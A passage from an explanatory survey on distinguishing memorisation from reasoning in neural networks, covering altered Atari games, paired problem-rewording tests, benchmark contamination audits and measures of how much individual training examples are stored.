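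People aren't perfect reasoners, so knowing the structure may still help them from the beginning. To check, we can compare how quickly the 2018 students found their first solution after practising on the same structure versus the other one. The published comparison combines the attempts for all the solutions, so it doesn't isolate the first.

### Written solutions and experience

The models read about one four-lever room, while people had played six three-lever rooms. Reading solutions is easier than playing because the model doesn't have to find them, but harder because successful sequences don't show which levers fail to move and the example names the levers by position, not colour. The experiment with models therefore tests whether a model can apply worked examples it has just read, while the experiment with people tests whether they can work out what several rooms have in common and use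 it in a larger one.

For a closer comparison, a tester could have the models play six three-lever rooms, keep the full record in the prompt, and then give them a four-lever room. In half the runs, the four-lever room should use the other structure. Xiang and colleagues' experiment has no runs that switch structures, so it can't separate the benefit of knowing the structure from the benefit of seeing any worked solution. The tester could also give people the written solutions without any practice.

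Even the improved version would test only what a model can learn from its prompt, because the model's weights don't change during the test. To find out whether training encodes a causal structure in the weights, the tester has to train a model on some rooms and test it on others, as in the experiments with reinforcement learning agents.

### Atari games with one thing changed

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on altered versions of Atari games. Their tool, HackAtari, changes values in a game's memory while the game runs. It can change an object's colour, which leaves the causal structure intact, or break a causal link between two objects.

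In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can predict where the ball is by watching the paddle. HackAtari can make that paddle stand still while the ball travels towards the agent. The game looks the same and should be no harder, but the paddle no longer shows where the ball is.

The table gives the scores of three kinds of agent on the original and altered games. All three had trained only on the originals.

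| Alteration | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the player is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Pong: the opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: the cars on the road stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| StarGunner: the flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

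IMPALA was the most robust of the agents that learned from the screen image, but its scoring lead over a random player fell by more than half on the altered versions of 10 of the 15 games that people also played. About 130 people each practised one of these games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the altered version. On average, they scored higher on the altered version in 13 games, slightly lower in one and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

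Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The Pong result supports this well, because the alteration removes a specific shortcut and most of the agents then perform much worse. But they had no reason to avoid that shortcut in the original game, where the paddle and the ball always moved together. The result is therefore better evidence about training on a single unvarying game than about what such networks can learn. People also know about roads and moving cars before they play Freeway, which helps them see that stationary cars are harmless.

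Kangaroo is weaker evidence. The player is a mother kangaroo trying to reach her joey, and the alteration removes the monkeys and coconuts that can kill her. But punching monkeys earns points, so the alteration also removes a source of reward. An agent that scored by fighting would lose those points however well it had learned the rest of the game. Blüml and colleagues see the preference for fighting over rescue as a sign that the agents have the wrong goal, although the agents were following the score they had trained on. A tester could separate the two effects by making the monkeys harmless but still worth points.

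Some of the agents received a list of objects and their positions instead of the screen image. Colour changes had little effect on these agents, but most changes to how a game works still caused large drops in performance. An agent that recognises objects in a new colour can evidently still fail if it has learned the wrong relation between them.

### Building the relation into the input

Two of the same researchers and their co-workers reported much smaller losses in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml et al., October 2026). They gave agents each object's position relative to the player. If the player is at (3, 4) and a cauldron is at (3, 9), the agent receives (0, 5), as it does whenever the cauldron is five places to the player's right.

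Agents were trained on 13 games and tested on HackAtari versions of ten of those games. With ordinary coordinates, an agent based on a transformer (the network design behind most language models) lost 30% of its score, and one with a simpler network lost 62%. With relative coordinates, the losses were 4% and 7%.

An agent that learned from the screen image also lost only 7%. This seems to contradict the 2025 results, but the two studies used different sets of games and measured losses differently. The earlier study subtracted a random player's score, while the later one subtracted the lowest possible score. The average loss depends on which alterations the tester chooses, so it isn't a general measure of how much an agent has learned about causes.

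When Derstroff and colleagues shifted the whole scene on the screen, performance fell by 88% for the image-based agent and by 50% and 44% for the two agents with ordinary coordinates. The agents with relative coordinates were almost unaffected, because subtracting the player's position cancels the shift before the network receives its input. The researchers had supplied this abstraction, much as Edmonds and colleagues supplied the possible structures to their model. The abstraction makes the agents more reliable, but their success on shifted scenes isn't evidence that they learned the relation in training.

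To find out which relations matter, Derstroff and colleagues built a simple game called Tag, in which an agent chases a target among moving distractors, and changed only the reference point for the coordinates. The agent caught the target 22.4 times in 500 steps when positions were relative to the player, and 20.7 times when they were relative to the target. It caught the target only 1.4 times when positions were relative to a fixed landmark, about the same as the 1.8 with ordinary coordinates. Coordinates relative to a landmark also cancel any shift of the whole scene, so cancelling shifts can't explain the improvement. The agent did well only when the input directly gave the relation between the player and the target.

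They also changed the number of distractors after training. The agent, trained with five, caught the target about as often with none or with ten. *JAXtari (2026)*, an Atari-style environment designed to be easy to modify, should make such single-factor tests simpler to run in more complicated games, where HackAtari can only change values in memory.

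## Altering known problems to test a finished model

The researchers who altered Atari games knew which games their agents had trained on. Someone testing a commercial language model usually doesn't know what the model was trained on and can't use a task generator to control what it trains on. But they can alter a problem the model already solves and compare its answers. If the model works out its answer from the problem, rewording the problem should make no difference, while changing a number that affects the solution should change the model's answer accordingly.

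### The two-sided edit test

Suppose a model gives the right answer, 57, to this question: "Mia buys 6 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 15 pencils. How many are left?" The tester writes two new versions:

- **Same meaning:** "How many pencils does Mia have after giving away 15, if she bought 6 boxes of 12?" The answer is still 57.
- **Changed meaning:** "Mia buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 15 pencils. How many are left?" The answer is now 69.

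There are four main outcomes:

| | Answers 69 for seven boxes | Still answers 57 for seven boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers 57 to the reworded question** | Works from the content of the problem | Recalls the answer after recognising the content, or overlooks the change |
| **Gives another answer to the reworded question** | Has a method that depends on familiar wording, or makes occasional slips | Recalls an answer tied to the original wording, most of which is still there when only one number changes |

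The tester needs both the reworded problem and the one with seven boxes, because a model that always answers 57 will get the reworded problem right, and a model that writes random numbers will almost never answer 57 for seven boxes. The tester should also check that the answer for seven boxes is right, since a model that answers 64 probably hasn't recalled the old answer but hasn't solved the problem either.

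Passing both halves of the test does not show how general the model's method is. A model that has learned only the pattern "boxes times pencils minus gifts", with a slot for each number, will pass both.

### Correct answers without written reasoning

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this test on models that normally write out their reasoning before they answer. When prevented from doing so, the models still got about 20% of first attempts at school mathematics problems right in languages such as English, French and Chinese. They could have calculated the answers internally or recalled them from training.

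To find out, the researchers took the problems each model had solved at least once in ten attempts without written reasoning. They made one version of each problem with a single number changed slightly, usually by 1 or 2, and another with new wording but the same numbers. The table shows how often the models gave the original answer after the number changed, which should be rare, and how often they gave the right answer after rewording.

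| Language and model size | Original answer after number change, no reasoning | Same, with reasoning | Right answer after rewording, no reasoning | Same, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 7 billion weights | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| English, 14 billion | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| English, 32 billion | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |
| Swahili, 7 billion | 52% | 19% | 45% | 35% |
| Swahili, 14 billion | 47% | 22% | 55% | 69% |
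| Swahili, 32 billion | 37% | 22% | 83% | 92% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised some answers but mostly recompute them. The figures are totals for each kind of edit, so they don't show how many problems had each of the four outcomes, but they limit what those numbers could be. On at least 49% of the problems (81% minus 32%), the largest model, working in English without reasoning, gave the right answer after rewording and didn't repeat the original answer after the number change. Recall tied to the original wording could explain its results on at most 19%. For the smallest model in Swahili, recall could explain the results on about half the problems.

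The true rate of recall is probably lower than the 27% to 52% in the first column. The researchers checked the altered problems with another language model and found that about 10% still had the original answer. Small changes to the answer also make coincidental matches likely. If the right answer moves from 38 to 39, a model that only estimates the total may well write 38 in one of its ten attempts. Larger changes would make these matches rarer. The researchers didn't report how often the models found the new answer, so the number changes are evidence against recall but not direct evidence of correct calculation.

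Some of the failures after rewording may be due to chance. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. In a second round with the same problem, it would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time. A tester can measure this effect by giving the model the unaltered problems again.

### A memorisation score for logic puzzles

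Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) had earlier turned the same idea into a score in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*. They trained models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says, "Ben and I are both knaves." A knight couldn't say this, so Ann is a knave and Ben must be a knight. If she instead says, "At least one of us is a knave," Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. A small change to one statement reverses the answer without making the puzzle much harder.

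The score is

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio),

where the consistency ratio is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after the alteration. For example, if a model solves 900 of 1,000 training puzzles, and still solves 540 of those 900 after the alteration, the consistency ratio is 0.6 and the score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A low score is only a sign of reasoning if accuracy is high, because a model that solves just 50 of the 1,000 puzzles can't score above 0.05.

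A model that has memorised nothing can still get a score above zero if it makes mistakes. For example, a model that solves any puzzle, old or new, with a probability of 70% will also solve about 70% of the altered versions of the puzzles it solved, which gives a score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Calculating the score on held-out puzzles too helps distinguish this unreliability from memorisation. The unreliable model scores 0.21 on both sets, while a model that has memorised its training puzzles scores higher on those. Xie and colleagues made this comparison with Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, and generally found higher scores on the training puzzles.

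The models' memorisation scores reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. Scores were lower when the researchers changed only the language, for instance by using unusual names or reordering the statements. The exception was a version in which knights lie and knaves tell the truth, where accuracy was nearly zero and Llama3-8B's memorisation score was about 0.8. The researchers point out that this may be because knights are ordinarily associated with honesty. A model that had never trained on the puzzles could make the same mistake, so the high score isn't a good measure of how many puzzles Llama3-8B had memorised.

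Memorisation and reasoning also improved together. As training continued, the memorisation score on training puzzles rose, but the share of solved puzzles that the model failed after alteration went down. Invented numbers show how both can happen:

| Stage of training | Puzzles solved out of 1,000 | Still solved after alteration | Consistency ratio | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 200 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
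| Late | 900 | 450 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The score nearly triples, even though the model now solves 450 puzzles in both forms, up from 40. In the real experiments, training on puzzles with one number of people usually also helped with other numbers. After GPT-4o-mini was trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles paired with only their answers, its accuracy on new eight-person puzzles rose from near zero to 52%. So a model with a high memorisation score may still be able to reason about the same kind of problem.

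### False alarms

A model can do worse on altered problems for reasons other than having memorised the originals. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times, which gave 50 equivalent sets of 100 problems. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the centre of their scores on the new sets. The researchers suggested that some of the original problems had been in the models' training data. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did.

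They were also struck by how much scores varied between equivalent sets. The best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points for one model and by about 15 for another. Chance alone can produce this. If a model solves each problem with a probability of 80%, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 percentage points,

and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically differ by about 18 points. The expected difference is smaller if some templates are easier than others. It is about 16 points if the model always solves half the templates and solves the rest 60% of the time. The variation therefore shows that the models made mistakes but says little about why.

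The lower average on the new sets is better evidence of memorisation, but it isn't conclusive. All the models answered the same 100 original problems, so if those happened to have slightly easier numbers, most models would score higher on them. The researchers kept the new numbers in similar ranges to limit this problem.

Some alterations make a problem harder. One of the templates asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. In a longer version, the price drops again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the answer is $24. A third version keeps that drop and adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, so the answer is $18. Accuracy fell as the researchers added clauses, as you would expect even from a model that had memorised nothing. To find out whether memorisation plays a part, a tester would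 need to compare the altered problems with new ones of the same length.

Unnatural wording can also mislead a model. In another test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added details that shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on problems like this fell by up to 65%.

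GSM-Symbolic treats subtracting the five small kiwis from the total as a failure to understand the mathematics. But details in school problems usually matter, and the word "but" in this problem suggests that the small kiwis should be treated differently. Several models did no better when the prompt included eight worked versions of the same problem without the extra detail. Those examples showed the right method, so the models probably misread the purpose of the detail. A tester could check this by giving the same problems to people, or by telling the model that some details may be irrelevant.

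Comparing each problem with its own altered version reduces the effect of chance. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 original problems and 74 of the altered versions. If ten problems went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time, so the drop could easily be luck.

### Familiar content and recalled answers

Pairing matters even more when the problems are about long documents, because a question's difficulty depends on so many details. For the benchmark *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) rewrote 300 Wikipedia passages to describe things that don't exist, and wrote 900 questions about them. Language models did worse on these than on 900 questions about real facts. But the factual questions came from three other collections and were about different passages, so the new questions may just have been harder, as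 a later team pointed out. The new questions also had no original answers to compare with a model's wrong answers, so the researchers couldn't check whether the model had recalled an original answer.

In *MemoReason*, that later team (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) designed a benchmark to avoid both problems. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia-style documents on well-known subjects, with 12 questions for each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing the names, dates and numbers, leaving the sentences otherwise unchanged. Each question still took the same steps to answer.

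Careless replacements would make the text incoherent, so the researchers wrote rules for each document. If a report mentions fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers must still add up. Events must stay in order, and lifespans must be plausible. The researchers also checked that the new names didn't belong to anything real, and removed some descriptions that would identify the original subject.

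For each question *i*, they calculated a paired difference:

Δᵢ = average score on the ten fictitious versions − score on the original.

A model that answers the original correctly but gets eight of the ten fictitious versions right has a difference of −0.2. To estimate the uncertainty, they drew 100 documents at random, allowing repeats and keeping each document's questions and versions together. Repeating this many times shows how much the average difference depends on the choice of documents. Drawing individual questions instead would make the result look too certain, because one confusing document can affect all 12 of its questions and their 120 fictitious versions.

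The table gives the results for all nine models. The drops are for questions whose answers change with the document. "Reasoning" questions require arithmetic, working with dates or some other inference, while "lookup" questions only require finding something stated in the text.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, fictitious | Drop on reasoning (points) | Drop on lookup (points) | Rate of original answers in failures on reasoning |
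|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 7.8 | 3.1 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 8.0 | 7.8 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 6.6 | 5.0 | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8% | 87.7% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.1% | 86.3% | 6.5 | 5.4 | 2.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 6.5 | 4.2 | 1.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 8.1 | 9.3 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 6.6 | 1.9 | 3.2% |
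| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.3% | 66.4% | 7.8 | 6.0 | 2.5% |

Every model did significantly worse on the fictitious reasoning questions. The largest drop for any one type of question was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on inferences that involved neither arithmetic nor dates. Over all 1,200 questions, the drops were between 1.3 and 5.3 points.

The last column helps show whether the models' errors come from recalling the original answer or from difficulty following unfamiliar names and dates. Suppose that in the original document a company was founded in 1937 and went public in 1949, and the question is how many years passed between the two events. The answer is 12. In a fictitious version with the dates 1931 and 1940, the answer is 9. A model that recalls the original answer will still give 12, while a model that has trouble following the new details might confuse two events and give 7.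 Since the models rarely gave the original answer, Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiar content helps the models reason, but that most of their errors don't come from directly recalling an answer.

The percentages in the last column probably understate recall. In a related check, the researchers averaged over questions and counted questions with no failures as zero, and the totals in their main results fit the same method. This method lowers the rate for a strong model, which has no failures on many questions. But even if Claude's recalled answers were concentrated in as few questions as possible, they would make up at most about 60 of its 325 wrong answers on these questions, or 19%. The limit is lower for every other model, so the conclusion holds.

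The fictitious names might also have stopped the models from recalling anything, so the researchers tested four models on versions with the original names but new numbers and dates. The models still gave the original answers at a rate of only 2% to 3%.

Recall may still have raised the scores on the original documents. A model could use a remembered fact when it agrees with the text and follow the text when it doesn't. It would then score lower on fictitious documents without ever giving the original answer. The low rates therefore show only that memory rarely overrides the document.

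Models may do worse on fictitious documents partly because they have trouble finding or copying unfamiliar names. The scores of GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B dropped about as much on lookup questions, which require almost no reasoning, as on reasoning questions. When the answer was the same in the original and fictitious documents, only three of the nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions. If the models simply found it harder to reason about fictitious documents, more of them should have done worse on these questions too.

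Familiarity is also difficult to measure. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, the researchers counted how often the original names appeared in its training data. Documents with more common names didn't show larger drops (correlation −0.10, not significant). But all the documents were about well-known subjects, so the test might have missed a difference between familiar and obscure names.

### When a model can recite the test

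A tester can sometimes check more directly whether a model has seen a problem by getting the model to reproduce it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a popular benchmark with 500 programming problems. In each problem, the model must fix a reported fault in one of 12 public software projects, and hidden tests check the fix.

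For each problem, the auditors gave GPT-5 the description, the original programmer's fix and the hidden tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get information about the problem from another model. All three models tested, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced either the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Claude quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini reproduced details of both the description and the fix when given only the problem's identification number.

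Nobody could guess such long, specific text, so the models must have been trained on at least some of the problems or fixes. GPT-5 might have revealed part of a solution, but another model checked the strongest cases for this. The audit doesn't report how many problems each model could recite, so we can't tell from it how much of the test was affected.

The auditors also reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name. A good programmer would probably fail this problem, so a model that passes it may well have seen the fix. A few problems like this can therefore help detect memorisation.

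GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included a setting that the description didn't require, and a remark that a later version of the software might have introduced it. This is good evidence of outside knowledge, but the model could have learned about the setting from the software's public release notes, even if the test wasn't in its training data.

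A model may also be able to recite a fix without needing it to solve the problem. OpenAI found evidence that exposure makes success more likely and argues that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure, but it didn't measure how much of a model's score depends on it. The two-sided test could help show whether a model relies on the original fix. In one problem, that fix makes a login function stop early if either the username or the password is missing. A tester could ask for the function to stop early only when the username is missing, and add a hidden test for a missing password. If the model still adds the password check, it is probably reproducing the original fix. The tester should also reword the original request, rename parts of the code, and check whether the model can still fix the fault.

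A newer test avoids some of this exposure but can have the same flaws. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the old test "Flawed". OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro after finding fewer and milder signs of exposure there and no model that could recite a complete fix. But in a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's problems were also broken.

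## Measuring how much of a single instance is stored

You can directly measure how much a model's success on a problem depends on having trained on it by training the same kind of network without that problem and comparing the two networks' answers to it.

### Training with and without the instance

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the memorisation of a training example *i* as

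mem(*i*) = P(correct on *i* after training with *i*) − P(correct on *i* after training without *i*).

"Correct" means matching the label in the training data, even if that label is wrong. Each probability is a share of training runs, because runs differ in their random starting weights.

Suppose the addition table has a misprint, 47 + 48 = 85. If 92 of 100 networks trained with the misprint answer 85, and 1 of 100 trained without it does, the score is 0.92 − 0.01 = 0.91. The score would be close to 0 for a correct entry that the networks can work out from the others.

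Measuring one example's score to within about 0.1 by leaving out only that example takes around 100 training runs, so scoring 50,000 examples this way would take five million. Feldman and Zhang instead draw random subsets containing 70% of the examples and train one network on each subset. Each example is missing from about 30% of the subsets, so the same networks can be used to score every example. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained 4,000 networks, about 2,800 with each photograph and 1,200 without it. This reduces the error due to chance to about 0.02. But these scores are for networks trained on 70% of the data. Training on all of it would give some photographs more lookalikes in the training set, which would probably lower their scores.

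The researchers also tried a shortcut that was 720 times faster. They trained one network on all the photographs, then retrained only its last layer on each subset. This found 38 photographs with scores above 0.25, while the full method found 18,099. The other layers had already trained on every photograph, so leaving one out of a subset did not remove its influence on them. A test would have the same flaw if it removed a problem from a language model's fine-tuning data when the model had already seen that problem in earlier training.

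A low score can have several causes. The network may be able to derive the answer without the example, it may fail to learn the example at all, or the training data may contain another copy of it. The network could also have stored an answer that it can derive anyway, so leaving the example out doesn't change its answer.

An example can have a high score even if the network learned more from it than its own answer. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the model failed on 47 + 48 because the step 4 + 4 + 1 had never occurred in training. If exactly one training problem had contained that step, that problem might have had a high score, even though the model could have reused the step in other sums. A tester can check for this by measuring influence, which is the same difference calculated for the answer to another problem.

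In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training photograph strongly influenced the network's accuracy on a test photograph of the same class. The pairs involved 888 test photographs. When they removed the training photographs in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Most of the 888 depended on a single training photograph that looked very similar, as you would expect from a network that classifies photographs by their similarity to stored examples. The strongest influences mostly came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same series, so part of the benefit of memorisation reflects overlap between the training and test sets.

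### The same measure for text

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) extended the measure to text. It replaced label accuracy with the share of a document's tokens (words or parts of words) that a model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. If models that trained on a document predict 70% of its tokens correctly and models that did not train on it predict 40%, the document's counterfactual memorisation is 0.30.

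For each of three text collections, the researchers trained 400 models on random quarters of about two million documents, so about 100 models trained on each document and about 300 did not. In a collection of news articles, a report written entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, a soup recipe scored 0.58, and a report about a student's suspension scored 0.28. Share-option articles that all followed one template scored about 0.04. The hardest texts also had low scores, because even the models that had trained on them predicted them badly.

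Documents with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39). In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how much training text a model reproduces word for word, and found that this increased with the number of copies, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. The two findings are compatible because removing one of fifty copies hardly changes what a model learns, however well it can reproduce the text. If a test problem appears on fifty websites, a tester should leave out all fifty copies together.

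These experiments trained models with about 112 million weights for 60 passes through the data, although accuracy on new text began to fall after about five. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how much is memorised by much larger models that see most of their text only a few times. Outsiders also can't retrain a commercial model with a document left out of its training data, so they need a measure that works on a finished model.

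### Storage in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure storage by how much a model helps to compress a text. They want to exclude anything the model could have worked out. A model that gives all 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ may have calculated them, even if the question and answer were in its training data. So they compare the model with a reference that represents general knowledge of the data, and define

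unintended memorisation of *x* = L(*x* | reference) − L(*x* | reference and model),

where L is the length in bits of the shortest description of *x*. This can't be calculated exactly, but a text to which a model gives probability *p* can be encoded in about −log₂ *p* bits. For the second term, the researchers use whichever of the two gives the text the higher probability. If the reference gives a sentence a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰ and the model gives it 1 in 2²⁵, the model has memorised 15 bits of it. If the model's probability is lower than the reference's, the result is zero.

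For ordinary text, nobody knows the true general regularities, so Morris and colleagues used reference models in their place, trained on a much larger collection that included the same texts. Anything a reference model had memorised would count as general knowledge, and the measure would underestimate how much the model being tested had stored.

Random strings avoid this difficulty because they have no regularities to learn. The researchers made strings of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048, so every string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They trained small models on larger and larger sets of these strings. The amount stored rose with the size of the set until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights stored about 25 million bits, enough for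 35,600 strings. These figures are lower limits on capacity, because a model trained with a better method might store more.

If the estimate holds for larger models, one with eight billion weights can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that was trained on about seven terabytes of text. Even if that text could be compressed to a tenth of its size, the model could hold only about 0.5% of it. But a single 704-bit string fits in the capacity of about 200 weights, so a limit on total storage cannot rule out that a model has stored a particular problem.

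The researchers also compared storage with recitation, using real text without duplicates. When the training set was very small, the models could complete every training text from its first 32 tokens. With large training sets, the success rate fell to almost exactly the rate for texts the models had never seen, so they were completing the remaining texts by generalising rather than by recalling them. Some models could complete none of their training texts, but a simple test based on how well they predicted a text could still identify most of the ones they had trained on, so they had retained traces of texts they couldn't recite.

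### A language with known costs

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, adapted the compression approach to an invented language, where they could calculate exactly how much the general rules compress the strings. The language has 60 symbols, ten in each of six categories (A, B, C, D, E and U). Every string contains one symbol from each category, in the order ABCDE, with the U symbol at the beginning or end.

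A model that knows nothing about the language gives all 60 symbols the same probability at each of the six positions. A string then costs

6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits.

A model that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which strings were in its training data, needs one bit for the position of U and log₂ 10 bits for the choice of each symbol:

1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.93 bits.

Knowing the grammar can therefore save 14.51 bits per string. If a model saves more than this on its training strings, the extra saving must come from information about those particular strings. This argument applies only to averages, because a model that slightly favours some symbols will save more than 14.51 bits on strings that contain them, even if it has never seen those strings.

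In this experiment, the training set contained 50,000 of the 100,000 possible ABCDE sequences, each with every choice and position of U, so it included exactly half of all grammatical strings. Memorising which half could therefore save at most one bit per training string on average, beyond what learning the grammar saves. The code length of held-out strings is a more sensitive sign of memorisation, because it can rise by many bits as a model assigns them less probability.

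Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes. In all three, the code lengths of training strings and held-out strings at first fell together towards 20.93 bits. The researchers first compared individual strings after 5,000 training steps, before the models had completed one pass through the training data. At that point, the models did not assign clearly shorter code lengths to the strings they had already been trained on.

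The models diverged later, depending on their size. The table compares their results with a rough estimate of each model's capacity, calculated from its published dimensions and Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per weight. Recording which of the 100,000 sequences were in training takes about 100,000 bits, one for each sequence.

| Model | Estimated capacity | Late in training | Training strings with a lower cost than the average held-out string |
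|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 8 dimensions | 7,000 bits | Both costs stay near 20.93 bits | Slightly over 50% |
| 2 layers, 32 dimensions | 106,000 bits | Moderate gap | About 88% |
| 4 layers, 64 dimensions | 750,000 bits | Large gap | Nearly 100% |

The smallest model had far too little capacity to store the training set, and its predictions continued to follow the grammar. The largest had several times the capacity it needed, and it eventually predicted held-out strings much worse than it had earlier in training.

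### Does memorisation come first?

Morris and colleagues write that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. Wang and colleagues see their own results as evidence against this, but the two groups measured different things. Morris and colleagues compared models at the end of training on datasets of different sizes, and found that the models began to do better on new text only when the dataset was too large for them to store. Wang and colleagues followed models through training on one dataset. A model that has memorised a small dataset by the end of training may well have generalised earlier, as Wang and colleagues' largest model did.

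The groups disagree about why models generalise. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model generalises because it can't store every example separately and has to share information between them. Wang and colleagues' largest model generalised early despite having plenty of spare capacity, so generalisation can begin without a shortage of capacity. A shortage could still help explain why the smallest model never lost its ability to generalise. These were tiny models learning a very regular language, so generalisation may not come before memorisation elsewhere. On some tasks, networks generalise only long after they have fitted the training data.

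Wang and colleagues' other study also supports early generalisation. It uses a second invented language, in which an M symbol is always followed by an N symbol, and a P symbol by a Q symbol, with 50 symbols in each category. A language model represents each symbol as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers averaged the positions of the M symbols and of the P symbols, then gave the model artificial symbols from 200 points along the line between the two averages.

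After only 300 training steps, or just over two passes through the data, the largest model predicted N after artificial symbols near the M end and Q after those near the P end, with its predictions changing smoothly in between. It had therefore learned a pattern that applied even to symbols that didn't exist. After 76,000 steps this pattern had weakened, and later it disappeared, with the model giving N very little probability even at the centre of the M symbols. The pattern faded without disappearing in a medium-sized model and remained stable in the smallest, which had much shorter training.

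The researchers conclude that early training organises the whole space of possible symbols, while later training concentrates on the points that the model has seen. The largest model lost the pattern but still gave N a high probability after real M symbols, so it may have kept the rule for real symbols. But a model that had only stored the training pairs would also expect an N, because each M symbol occurred with about 40 of the 50 N symbols in training. The strings of six symbols are better evidence of whether the model kept the rule, because the researchers scored complete combinations that were absent from training.

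### Which instances are stored

Feldman argued in 2019 that accurate learners need to memorise rare cases. Many natural datasets contain a lot of unusual kinds of example that each occur only once or twice. A learner can infer little about these kinds from the rest of the data, so it will get new examples of them right only if it has memorised the ones it saw. It also can't distinguish a rare but genuine example from a mislabelled one, because both conflict with everything else it has learned, so it has to memorise both.

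Feldman and Zhang tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. About 32% of the training photographs had memorisation scores of at least 0.3, and the high-scoring photographs were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled images. Removing that 32% from training lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, but it suggests that the high-scoring photographs were more useful than average, even though some were mislabelled.

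*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found the opposite. Diffusion models learn to generate images or strings by gradually removing noise. The researchers trained them on 20,000 different 16-symbol strings from a grammar that allows 6.44 billion. The grammar builds strings from parts, some more common than others. At regular points during training, the researchers had each model generate 100,000 strings and recorded when an exact copy of each training string first appeared.

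Training strings made of common parts appeared earlier on average. Duplicates can't explain this, since every training string was unique. A model with no memory of the training set would also generate common strings more often, so a few may have appeared by chance. But with 6.44 billion possible strings, chance should explain little of the effect, at least when the unequal frequencies are near the top of the grammar. The researchers found the same order with celebrity photographs, where images with common combinations of features, such as hair and make-up, appeared first.

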